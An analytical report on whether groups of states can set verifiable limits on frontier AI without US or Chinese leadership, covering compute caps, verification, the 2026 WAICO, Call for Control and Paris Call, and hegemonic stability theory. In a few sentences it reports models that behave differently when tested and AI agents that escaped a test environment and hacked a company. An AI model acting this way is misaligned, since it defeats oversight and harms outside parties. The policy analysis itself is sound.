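# Can groups of states set verifiable limits on frontier AI when no great power leads?

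## What would a verifiable limit on frontier AI be, and what is a club?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An international limit on frontier AI would be a rule, agreed between governments, that stops developers from building or releasing some of those systems. One might expect a leading power to organise such a limit, meaning a state able and willing to bear a disproportionate share of the burden of making and enforcing the rules. The two candidates are the United States and China. If neither leads, the question is what other states could do without them, and in particular whether a club of states could enforce a limit.

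### Frontier models, training and deployment

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists and not a statement of UN policy, uses "frontier" for models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. A model can therefore be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next without changing. Lawmakers need a more stable definition, and they have mostly used the amount of computation that went into making the model.

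That computation happens in training, when the developer runs a very large amount of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, not the number per second. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and busy 40% of the time, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

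Developers increasingly keep their training compute secret, but outsiders can estimate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes three methods used by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculates compute from the hardware and how developers used it, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. If it can do neither, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute researchers already know. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, which it labels speculative.

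Deployment comes afterwards, when the developer lets other people use the finished model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's law on frontier developers, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. So a company that runs a powerful model only for its own staff has not deployed it. The law also requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use, apparently to cover this gap.

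### Three kinds of limit

A compute cap forbids training runs that use more than a stated amount of compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites a 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for a treaty that would impose one worldwide. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI could still have trained GPT-4, but by Epoch's estimates xAI could not have trained Grok 3 or Grok 4. A cap is attractive because developers know before starting a run whether it is legal, and inspectors can in principle count operations without a theory of what makes a model dangerous.

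The number of operations used to train a model is a loose proxy for its ability. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one-eightieth of the figure for Grok 3, which came out nine months earlier. Yet Kimi scores higher on Epoch's index of capabilities (145 against 139). Both compute figures are estimates, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. A cap that restricts the most capable models today will allow much more capable ones in a few years unless the states that set it keep lowering it. The cap also needs to specify which operations count, because developers now get more of their gains from post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. California's definition of a frontier model,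 which starts above 10²⁶ operations, includes later fine-tuning in the total.

A capability threshold attaches a duty or a ban to what a model can do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe its general form as a requirement that a model score below a set value on a specified test of risk. For instance, states might forbid developers to keep training any model that can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. Unlike a compute cap, this targets the danger directly. But developers must build at least much of the model before anyone can test it, and the tests are unreliable. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that some models can distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in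 each. Such a model could score below a threshold that it actually exceeds.

A condition on deployment regulates a model's release but not its training. In one example from Baker and colleagues, developers would have to test how far each new frontier model increases access to weapons of mass destruction. If the tests pointed to an unmanageable risk, developers would have to fix the problem and confirm the fix with further tests before deploying the model on a large scale. This is the mildest kind of limit, since a developer whose model passes loses only some time. It also does the least to address dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the weights or a model escaping control inside the company that built it.

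These can be combined, and probably would be. A government might use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which ones developers may release. Baker and colleagues raise a difficulty that applies to all such rules, even in combination. Inspectors could establish beyond doubt that a model used fewer than X operations or scored below Y, but X and Y may not be the right thresholds for preventing the harm that worried governments.

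### Four tests

People often speak of "binding rules", "limits", "verification" and "enforcement" as though one brought the others with it. They come apart easily, so it helps to ask about each on its own:

1. Does the arrangement bind? The parties have a legal duty to comply and have not merely announced an intention.
2. Does it limit anything? There is some system that a developer could otherwise train or release and now may not.
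3. Can others check compliance? Verification is the means by which one party gains confidence, without relying on trust, that another is keeping the rule.
4. Does a breach cost the violator something? The cost might be a fine, a trade restriction or the loss of access to chips.

California's law does well on some of these and fails another. It is binding, and violators face civil penalties. Compliance can be partly checked, because developers must publish reports and notify a state office of serious incidents, although much of the information comes from the developers themselves. But the law sets no ceiling. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, a developer may train and release a model of any size, as long as it publishes a transparency report by the time of release. Large developers must also write down the capability thresholds they use and comply with their own published frameworks, so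 any limit is one the company chose and can revise.

Governments can also fail by setting a strict cap in a non-binding declaration. They can make the cap binding but give nobody the means to detect violations, or they can detect a violation and do nothing.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses "verification" broadly, to mean one party's ability to attest to another's actions. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use a narrower sense, which is the relevant one for a limit: any process by which the member states of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation adopted today, but could after about five years of serious effort, mainly by attaching checks to the chips.

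Verification and enforcement can overlap in practice. A chip could verify a limit by reporting a forbidden training run, and also enforce it by blocking the run. Baker and colleagues urge caution with equipment that does both, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. They also point out that an inspected state may refuse to cooperate. Other parties can treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, or the agreement can define it as a violation, but somebody still has to respond to it.

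### What makes a group of states a club

A club is a group of states that gives its members benefits it can deny to outsiders, in return for keeping its rules. If a group of countries reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, the countries that stayed out are safer too, and the group cannot deny them that safety. These outsiders are free riders, because they benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves. A club tries to solve this problem by adding another benefit that it can withhold (economists call such a benefit excludable), so that countries lose something by staying out.

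For AI, the obvious candidate is computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, and their owners can refuse to sell or rent them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sketches a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check the notification before granting access to a large cluster, and governments could restrict that access to certified developers from participating jurisdictions. Membership would then benefit a company that wants to train large models, provided it cannot get enough chips elsewhere, a condition that is hard to meet.

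A universal treaty, by contrast, is open to every state. If all of them join, there are no outsiders to worry about, but negotiators may have to weaken the rules until the most reluctant important state will accept them. A bilateral deal suits cases in which two parties hold most of what it restricts. The United States and the Soviet Union made such a deal in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Harack and colleagues credit partly to new methods of verifying missiles. A voluntary declaration, like those governments have issued at AI summits, creates no legal duty, and a signatory can usually ignore it without consequence.

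The categories overlap a bit, and the important distinction is whether outsiders lose something they want. Club members can bind themselves by treaty, and a treaty open to all works much like a club if it restricts trade with states that refuse to join.

### Why limit frontier AI, and why not

States might want limits for three reasons. The first is misuse. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the review that Bengio chairs, lists crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control and people may find it very hard or impossible to regain it. The third is strategic instability. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports concerns that competition over frontier AI will speed its integration into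 military systems and push major powers towards more direct confrontation. Because this danger comes from the race itself, it can arise even if no AI system malfunctions and no criminal obtains one, and a state cannot escape it by being careful at home.

Much the same is true of the other two. If one country holds back a model that would help terrorists make a weapon, and a rival releases a similar model carelessly, the terrorists still get their help. The country that held back has also given up whatever economic or military advantage its model would have brought. Baker and colleagues make this point about one-sided restraint, and they describe lawmakers in both the United States and China retreating from stricter proposals, in each case with an eye on falling behind the other. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which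 each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to what they end up with. Verification can help because each side can then make its restraint depend on seeing the other's. (A government that thought its own frontier project was likely to end in disaster would have reason to stop regardless. Evidently few governments think so.)

The first argument against limits is that they would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. California's legislators named advances in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science among the likely benefits in the same act that regulates frontier developers. A compute cap cannot separate models that would help design drugs from models that would help design pathogens, partly because the same model may do both. Deaths that a drug would have prevented count against the cap, even if nobody can ever identify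 the people who would have lived.

Sceptics also have considerable grounds for doubting the risks. Baker and colleagues, who favour preparing for verification, acknowledge that the comparison between AI and nuclear war is a "debated view". ASIS International, a security professionals' association, calls loss of control "hypothesized" in its summary of the 2026 expert review. AAP published a comment on the same review reporting few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence. A sceptic can fairly ask why governments should accept a definite loss now to avoid a harm that nobody can measure. Verification can also expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

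This argument is much stronger against a low, permanent compute cap, which would block useful models along with dangerous ones based only on the compute used, than against a condition on deployment, which would let a safe model reach the public after a delay. Weak evidence of danger also doesn't show that a model is safe, so a government that is unsure has a reason to want it tested. Still, anyone proposing a strict limit needs to explain why the risk justifies the loss, and that justification is not widely agreed.

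### Where the frontier is

The United States dominates frontier AI development, with China a clear second. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France, Britain and Canada, though "notable" is a looser category than "frontier". The Next Web (2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It is less clear how far Chinese models trail American ones. The gap averages seven months in Epoch AI's data, which run to December 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a US government assessment of a leading Chinese model in April 2026, puts it at about eight. Stanford HAI's *Inside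 the AI Index* has the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. These figures need not conflict, because a difference in scores does not convert neatly into months.

A compute cap that bound only middle powers (states with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China) would therefore restrain very few of the developers it was meant for. To matter, such a club would have to control something that American or Chinese developers need. Chip fabrication is at least one candidate. According to Stanford HAI, a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

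## Is any great power willing to lead, and what have groups of states agreed so far?

Middle powers would have less need for a club if the United States or China were organising limits on frontier AI. The United States has publicly refused to do so. China's position is less clear, because it has founded an international organisation for AI and its leaders speak warmly of global governance. Other governments have also issued statements, but some press reports make these sound stronger than they are.

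### The United States

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He also announced that the US government would use the term "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". In American documents, SI therefore means AI in general, not a more advanced kind of system.

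Much of Trump's case rests on competition with China. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reproduces his social media post from the day before the speech, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He also promised to preserve the American lead. This attitude could limit what verification achieves. Better inspections could reassure a government that rejects restraint only because its rival might cheat. But a government that expects to win the race, and cares a lot about winning, might reject a cap even if nobody could cheat on it.

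Trump also doubts that AI poses much danger. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change. An advocate of limits would therefore have to persuade him both that the danger is real and that restraint would not let China win.

American reluctance goes back at least to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Sixty-one countries, including China, France and India, initially signed a declaration there in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain did not, Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reports, and Vice-President J.D. Vance warned in a speech there that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The declaration dealt with matters such as market concentration and sustainability, and a government that would not sign it is unlikely to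 sponsor a treaty against large training runs.

The administration doesn't oppose every restraint. Trump has said that the Justice Department could monitor the technology if necessary, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants to keep the ability to intervene, according to Mint. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in a meeting on AI safety hosted by France in November, although the United States did not sign the resulting text. American officials also talk to China about AI risks. But Trump has ruled out letting other states control what American developers do, which is more or less what an international limit would involve.

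In September 2026 the White House also reached a voluntary accord with leading American developers. The accord is between the companies and their own government, so if another country relied on it and restrained its own developers, that country would have no treaty to invoke if the American companies later withdrew.

The United States will organise other governments around AI when the purpose is to secure supplies. Through Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, it works with partner countries to protect the AI supply chain, from critical minerals to chips. This is a kind of leadership, and it covers hardware that a club might want to withhold from developers who break its rules, but the partners' aim is to make sure they can build AI.

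Some US AI companies want more oversight than Trump does. In the week of his speech, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI went to the UN to ask for it, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). Their support weakens the claim that any limit must be hostile to the industry, and it might help a later administration win support for a treaty. But companies cannot make treaties, and neither man can commit his competitors to limits.

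### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. The next day, President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a major Chinese move to answer the call of the Global South, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had proposed in 2023.

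The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among them. The only complete list found for this report is from a car site, Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, but it has 29 names and matches AsiaOne's regional totals. The list includes no member of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) or the European Union.

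This does not appear to amount to leading on limits. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its members are to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair direction, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The release reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) adds that the organisation will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and a "people-centered principle". Neither account mentions a ban on building any kind of system, a right to inspect data centres, or a penalty for breaking a rule. News summaries leave things out, but it would be odd for both to omit a power to inspect Chinese data centres, which would probably be the most remarkable thing in the agreement.

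China has taken the initiative, and by hosting WAICO it has accepted some of the burden of running an international body. Leading on limits would be a much greater burden, because China would have to restrain its own companies. Of WAICO's 29 founders, only China appears in the Stanford HAI count of notable models given earlier, so any cap WAICO adopted would for now restrict Chinese developers and hardly anyone else. The other 28 could ask China to accept a cap, but they have little to bargain with.

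WAICO could still prove useful, because if China ever wanted limits that its partners would accept as legitimate, it could propose them there. The organisation has a founding treaty, a headquarters and members on several continents, and states sometimes give an existing organisation new tasks because that is easier than creating another. Chinese leaders have also been more willing than American ones to endorse common texts, such as the declaration of February 2025. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI.

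Still, there is little evidence that China wants limits on frontier AI. Xi has argued that no single country should dominate AI. That argument is about who gets access to the technology, and developing countries have good reasons to welcome it, but it is compatible with building more powerful models as fast as possible and sharing them widely. China also joined neither of the 2026 declarations described below, the ones that deal most directly with frontier risks.

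### The September call for control

The day before Trump's speech, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and reports by Anthropic and Meta of break-ins by their own models, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

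Reports give different numbers of signatories. The official list, in the Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo both represent Finland and Ursula von der Leyen is president of the European Commission. The office's Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 20 countries. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report based on Politico's coverage, gives 22 states, apparently by counting each name as a country.

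The 20 countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China are missing, as were Britain, France, Italy and Poland when the call was launched. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had helped to found WAICO two months earlier, so these governments evidently do not see the Chinese organisation and the Nordic initiative as rivals they must choose between.

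The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region obtain the expertise to evaluate models. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

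These requests are weaker than they first appear. The signatories call for "mandatory" testing, but they put it inside protocols that companies are to develop and could usually revise. They do not say which authority would require the testing or what would happen to a company that skipped it. They also do not say that a model must pass its tests before release, so a developer could run every test, get alarming results, publish them, and still release the model.

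The third request is only to "explore" the idea of an institution, so a government could satisfy it by commissioning a study and then rejecting the idea. Even if states created the institution, crossing a capability threshold would lead to a meeting, where they might agree to stop something but the call doesn't oblige them to. "Enable verification" could mean an agency whose inspectors visit data centres, or an office that publishes optional methods for national authorities.

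Some reporters made the statement sound firmer than it is. Gulf News wrote that the leaders had urged "binding safety measures", and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks. The official text does not use the word "binding" or commit to inspections. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly reports that the statement is not a binding regulation and does not create an agency, specify thresholds, or set up compulsory testing.

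The two sponsors do seem to want something stronger. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Støre compares the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites. According to DCNews, Stubb told Politico that he too would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea just because it involved the UN. This is sensible if he hopes to win over Trump, but it also means that the 20 governments have endorsed an idea without settling who would carry out inspections or what they would inspect.

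The signatories also did not ask for a slowdown, although several technology executives, including Amodei and Altman, had called for one earlier that month. Executives may have been more willing to ask because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, which gives its chief executive a reason to want a rule for everyone. Prime ministers would have to make that rule and take the blame for any harm it caused.

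Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thinks seeking a global agreement is a distraction. It would take years to negotiate, he says in the cash.ch article, and the companies would carry on in the meantime. He argues that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

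Spielkamp has a point about timing and penalties. A statement that threatens nobody is unlikely to change the behaviour of a company that expects to earn billions from its next model, whereas a credible threat of prison might. But the plan relies heavily on the American authorities, and America's president has promised to encourage AI, "not rein it in". It would also punish developers after a hack or some other offence, which would not necessarily stop anyone from training a dangerous model. And neither authority could enforce its laws inside China. National enforcement and an international limit are not really alternatives, since national authorities would do most of the work of enforcing a treaty.

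As the beginning of a club, the September group lacks important members. Canada is the only signatory in the Stanford HAI count, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, all important to AI chip production, did not sign. The group's strength is its range of members, which include large economies such as Germany and Australia, two Gulf states, two African states and Singapore. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards require international cooperation.

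### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 people in Paris and by video for talks that ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the Paris declaration of February 2025. In the published text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories affirm a common responsibility for building advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available.

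Only six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had already supported the September call. Unusually, companies signed alongside heads of government. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society and research organisations also signed. Some reports mention seven companies, but that is the number that took part in the meeting.

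The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined the discussion, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but their countries are not among the six. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. If important states insist on different approaches, they can still share test results, but they will struggle to agree on a common limit.

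ABC Color gives the fullest account of what the signatories promised. Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. The evaluations will focus on misuse (cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) and on loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They will also strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

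Other promises apply to only one group. Developers of advanced models have promised to disclose known capabilities, limitations and risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems, strengthen internal oversight, and set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and have committed to clarifying who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

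This is more concrete than the September call, and a public repository could be especially useful. A government without its own testing institute now has to rely on what developers choose to disclose or what a friendly institute shares. Standardised results would let it compare models and notice when a company had stopped reporting. If the liability promise became law, it could eventually make companies pay for harm they cause.

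None of this sets a limit on frontier AI, however. Stanciuc reports that the signatories set no shared risk limits, and that the French AI-safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power. A company could install the promised shutdown mechanism and never use it, because nobody has agreed when it must. Libnanews reports that the French communiqué also contains no timetable or sanctions.

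OpenAI and Anthropic have some reason to keep these promises, because they made them in front of six governments and a large audience, and breaking them would be embarrassing. But embarrassment works best against a company that breaks a clear promise, and "make evaluation easier" is not very clear. A company can honour it while giving evaluators less time or access than they need. Google and Meta lose no benefit by staying out, and they have little reason to hurry because the Paris Call remains open to new signatories.

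American companies' participation may matter more than the wording. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all accepted, at least in principle, that foreign governments have a legitimate interest in how they test and control their models. If a group of states later made outside testing a condition of access to its markets, it could point out that these companies had already agreed to something similar. But the text they signed has no penalties, so their signatures are little evidence of whether they would accept an enforceable rule.

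### UN bodies and the safety-institute network

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that deal with AI in general: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel (separate from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose brief on verification appeared earlier) assesses evidence for governments without prescribing policy. The Dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss AI governance. Both are more open than the smaller groups, but neither can compel anyone to act.

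The panel had produced its first thematic brief by the time of the September call. Sada El-Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Guterres welcomed the brief and invited outside experts, including people at frontier developers and safety institutes, to contribute to the panel's work. A trusted scientific body could help reduce governments' disagreement about how serious the risks are, which is one obstacle to a limit, but it cannot help much with a government that accepts the risks and wants to race anyway.

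The network of AI safety institutes is smaller and more technical. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since been renamed to emphasize measurement, evaluation and science. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. The signatories of the Paris Call intend to draw on its work for their common evaluation framework, according to ABC Color. This work is valuable groundwork for a treaty with capability thresholds, because states cannot agree that a model has crossed a threshold until they agree on how to measure its capabilities.

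The institutes compare methods, but they are not inspectors, and their network cannot compel an unwilling company to provide a model. Bilateral arrangements also provide for cooperation rather than inspection. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, issued after a meeting on 12 November 2026, British and Norwegian ministers undertake to explore closer cooperation on testing and evaluation between the UK's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway. The statement also covers joint work on AI for defence and on computing infrastructure. Norway is thus promoting international oversight of AI while seeking more AI for itself. This is not hypocritical, but it suggests that even the governments keenest on oversight would be reluctant to give up AI's benefits.

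### The G20 in 2027

Støre has said he would like the G7 and the British presidency of the G20 to take up the September proposal because they are more focused than the UN. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. According to Libnanews, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that he would make AI a priority in the G20's discussions and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. His government wants to advance international standards while encouraging the use of AI in areas such as cancer and dementia treatment.

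At the G20, middle powers would be negotiating with both great powers. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump or Xi could remove anything he disliked, and its declarations are not treaties. Britain might well secure common language on testing or incident reports, which both could accept without giving up much. A compute cap would also need American and Chinese agreement, and a club is necessary because those two governments are unwilling to lead.

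### How the arrangements score

The table applies the four tests to each international arrangement. It leaves out the White House accord, which is between a government and companies, and Pax Silica, whose purpose is to secure supply. WAICO gets credit for its founding treaty even though its reported terms don't restrict anyone's models. The two declarations address dangerous models, testing and verification, but are not legally binding.

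| Arrangement | Members and notable absentees | Does it bind? | Does it limit anything? | Can others check compliance? | Does a breach cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (July 2026) | 29 states, including China and Russia; no G7 or EU member | Yes, as a founding treaty | No limit reported | No inspection power reported | No penalty reported |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | 20 states and the European Commission at launch; not the United States, China, Britain or France | No | No; it asks for tests before release but does not require a model to pass | No; it asks states to explore a body that could enable this | No |
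| Paris Call (November 2026) | 6 states, 10 companies and 4 other organisations; not the United States, China, Google or Meta | No | No | Partly, if developers admit evaluators and publish results | Embarrassment only |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Serve the whole UN membership | No | No | No | No |
| Safety-institute network | Founders include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU; not China | No | No | No, though members develop methods that inspectors could use | No |

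## Can states cooperate without a leading power?

Some scholars of international relations believe states rarely sustain cooperation that requires sacrifice unless one dominant state carries most of the burden, a view known as hegemonic stability theory. They would not be surprised that governments have agreed on no limit on frontier AI while neither great power leads. Other scholars think a group of states can carry that burden together. Economists who study environmental treaties have worked out how large such a group can get, which depends mainly on whether it punishes outsiders.

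### Kindleberger and the 1930s

The theory began with an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the American economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump was so deep and long because no country took responsibility for the world economy. Eichengreen and DeLong quote his summary in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*: "In 1929, the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't."

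Kindleberger wanted the responsible country to keep its market open to goods that others were desperate to sell, lend abroad when business was bad, and supply cash in a panic. No country supplied that cash in 1931, when a banking crisis spread from Vienna to Berlin and then London. According to Kindleberger (1988) in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, the new Bank for International Settlements tried to raise loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more to central Europe, and France and the United States had not yet accepted that the problem was theirs. Cooperation on trade also failed, as more than forty countries retaliated against the American tariff of 1930.

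A small country has little reason to pay, because its contribution barely changes the outcome. A very large country can make a noticeable difference on its own, so it may find paying worthwhile even while everyone else free-rides.

Joseph Nye (2017), an American political scientist, used the phrase "Kindleberger trap" for the danger that China would repeat America's mistake of replacing the leading power without taking on its responsibilities. He warned President-elect Donald Trump to worry about a China that "seems too weak rather than too strong". On AI, Trump's own government now looks more like the America of 1929, because it has most of the world's AI computing power but does not want to lead.

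Kindleberger also warned that two powers might compete to lead, that one might be unable to lead and the other unwilling, or that each might keep a veto without proposing anything. The United States and China already compete over AI, and either could veto a G20 text. Kindleberger thought the most attractive alternative was for states to give international institutions real authority, but suspected it was also the least likely because it was so difficult.

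The Depression is weak evidence for a general law, however. It is one episode, and economists disagree about its causes. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz mainly blamed monetary policy. If they were right, better central banking might have prevented much of the damage without a leading power. Stopping a bank run also requires someone to supply a lot of money within hours, whereas limiting AI requires states to give something up for as long as the limit lasts. A group of states that couldn't stop a bank run might still manage to limit AI.

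### Could a group take the leader's place?

Robert Keohane, who gave hegemonic stability theory its name, became its best-known critic. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) describes the theory as the view that strong international rules develop more easily when power is concentrated in one state. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that states can cooperate without a dominant state because institutions make agreements easier to negotiate and let governments see who is cheating. Governments that deal with each other repeatedly also have a reason to keep their commitments, since a government that cheats loses the others' cooperation later.

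This argument gives good reason to doubt that cooperation must collapse when a leader declines, but it is less encouraging about AI. Keohane was mostly explaining why institutions built under American dominance could outlast it, and he thought states could maintain old institutions more easily than they could create new ones. States have no strong existing institution for frontier AI. His mechanism also depends on governments noticing cheating, which Harack and colleagues think they could not yet do for rules on data-centre computation.

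Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes two kinds of leader that the theory tends to conflate: a benevolent leader, which supplies the public good itself and lets others enjoy it, and a coercive leader, which forces the others to contribute. Snidal argued that a small group can supply the good in place of a single leader, as long as its members together gain more from the good than they give up to supply it. When a dominant state declines, the states just below it receive a larger share of the benefits and so have more reason to contribute.

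Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agree with Snidal that a leader's decline need not end cooperation, but they call his defence of the claim ill-founded and offer a different model to support it. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, reports that critics have also challenged hegemonic stability theory's assumption that free trade is a public good. Countries can close their markets to particular outsiders. A group that can withhold the benefit has a remedy for free-riding that doesn't require a dominant state.

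Kindleberger himself describes a group that worked at least some of the time, a network that central banks set up in 1961 to lend one another currencies in a crisis. He calls it ideal for that purpose, but adds that the banks with strong currencies must lead it and that it falters when one of them holds back. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes that several great powers could act as a "group hegemon" if they together had enough power and an institution that shaped their behaviour.

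So a small group is not always enough. The central banks had the currencies that a country in crisis needed. Middle powers have few frontier developers of their own to restrain, so they would have to act as Snidal's coercive leader and make the United States and China restrain their companies.

### Treaties that nobody can enforce

No world government exists to punish a state that breaks a treaty, and a state can usually refuse to join or later withdraw. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore studies treaties that hold only because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He finds that these treaties achieve little when many countries share an environmental resource, both in a model where membership and terms emerge together and in one where states face the same choice repeatedly.

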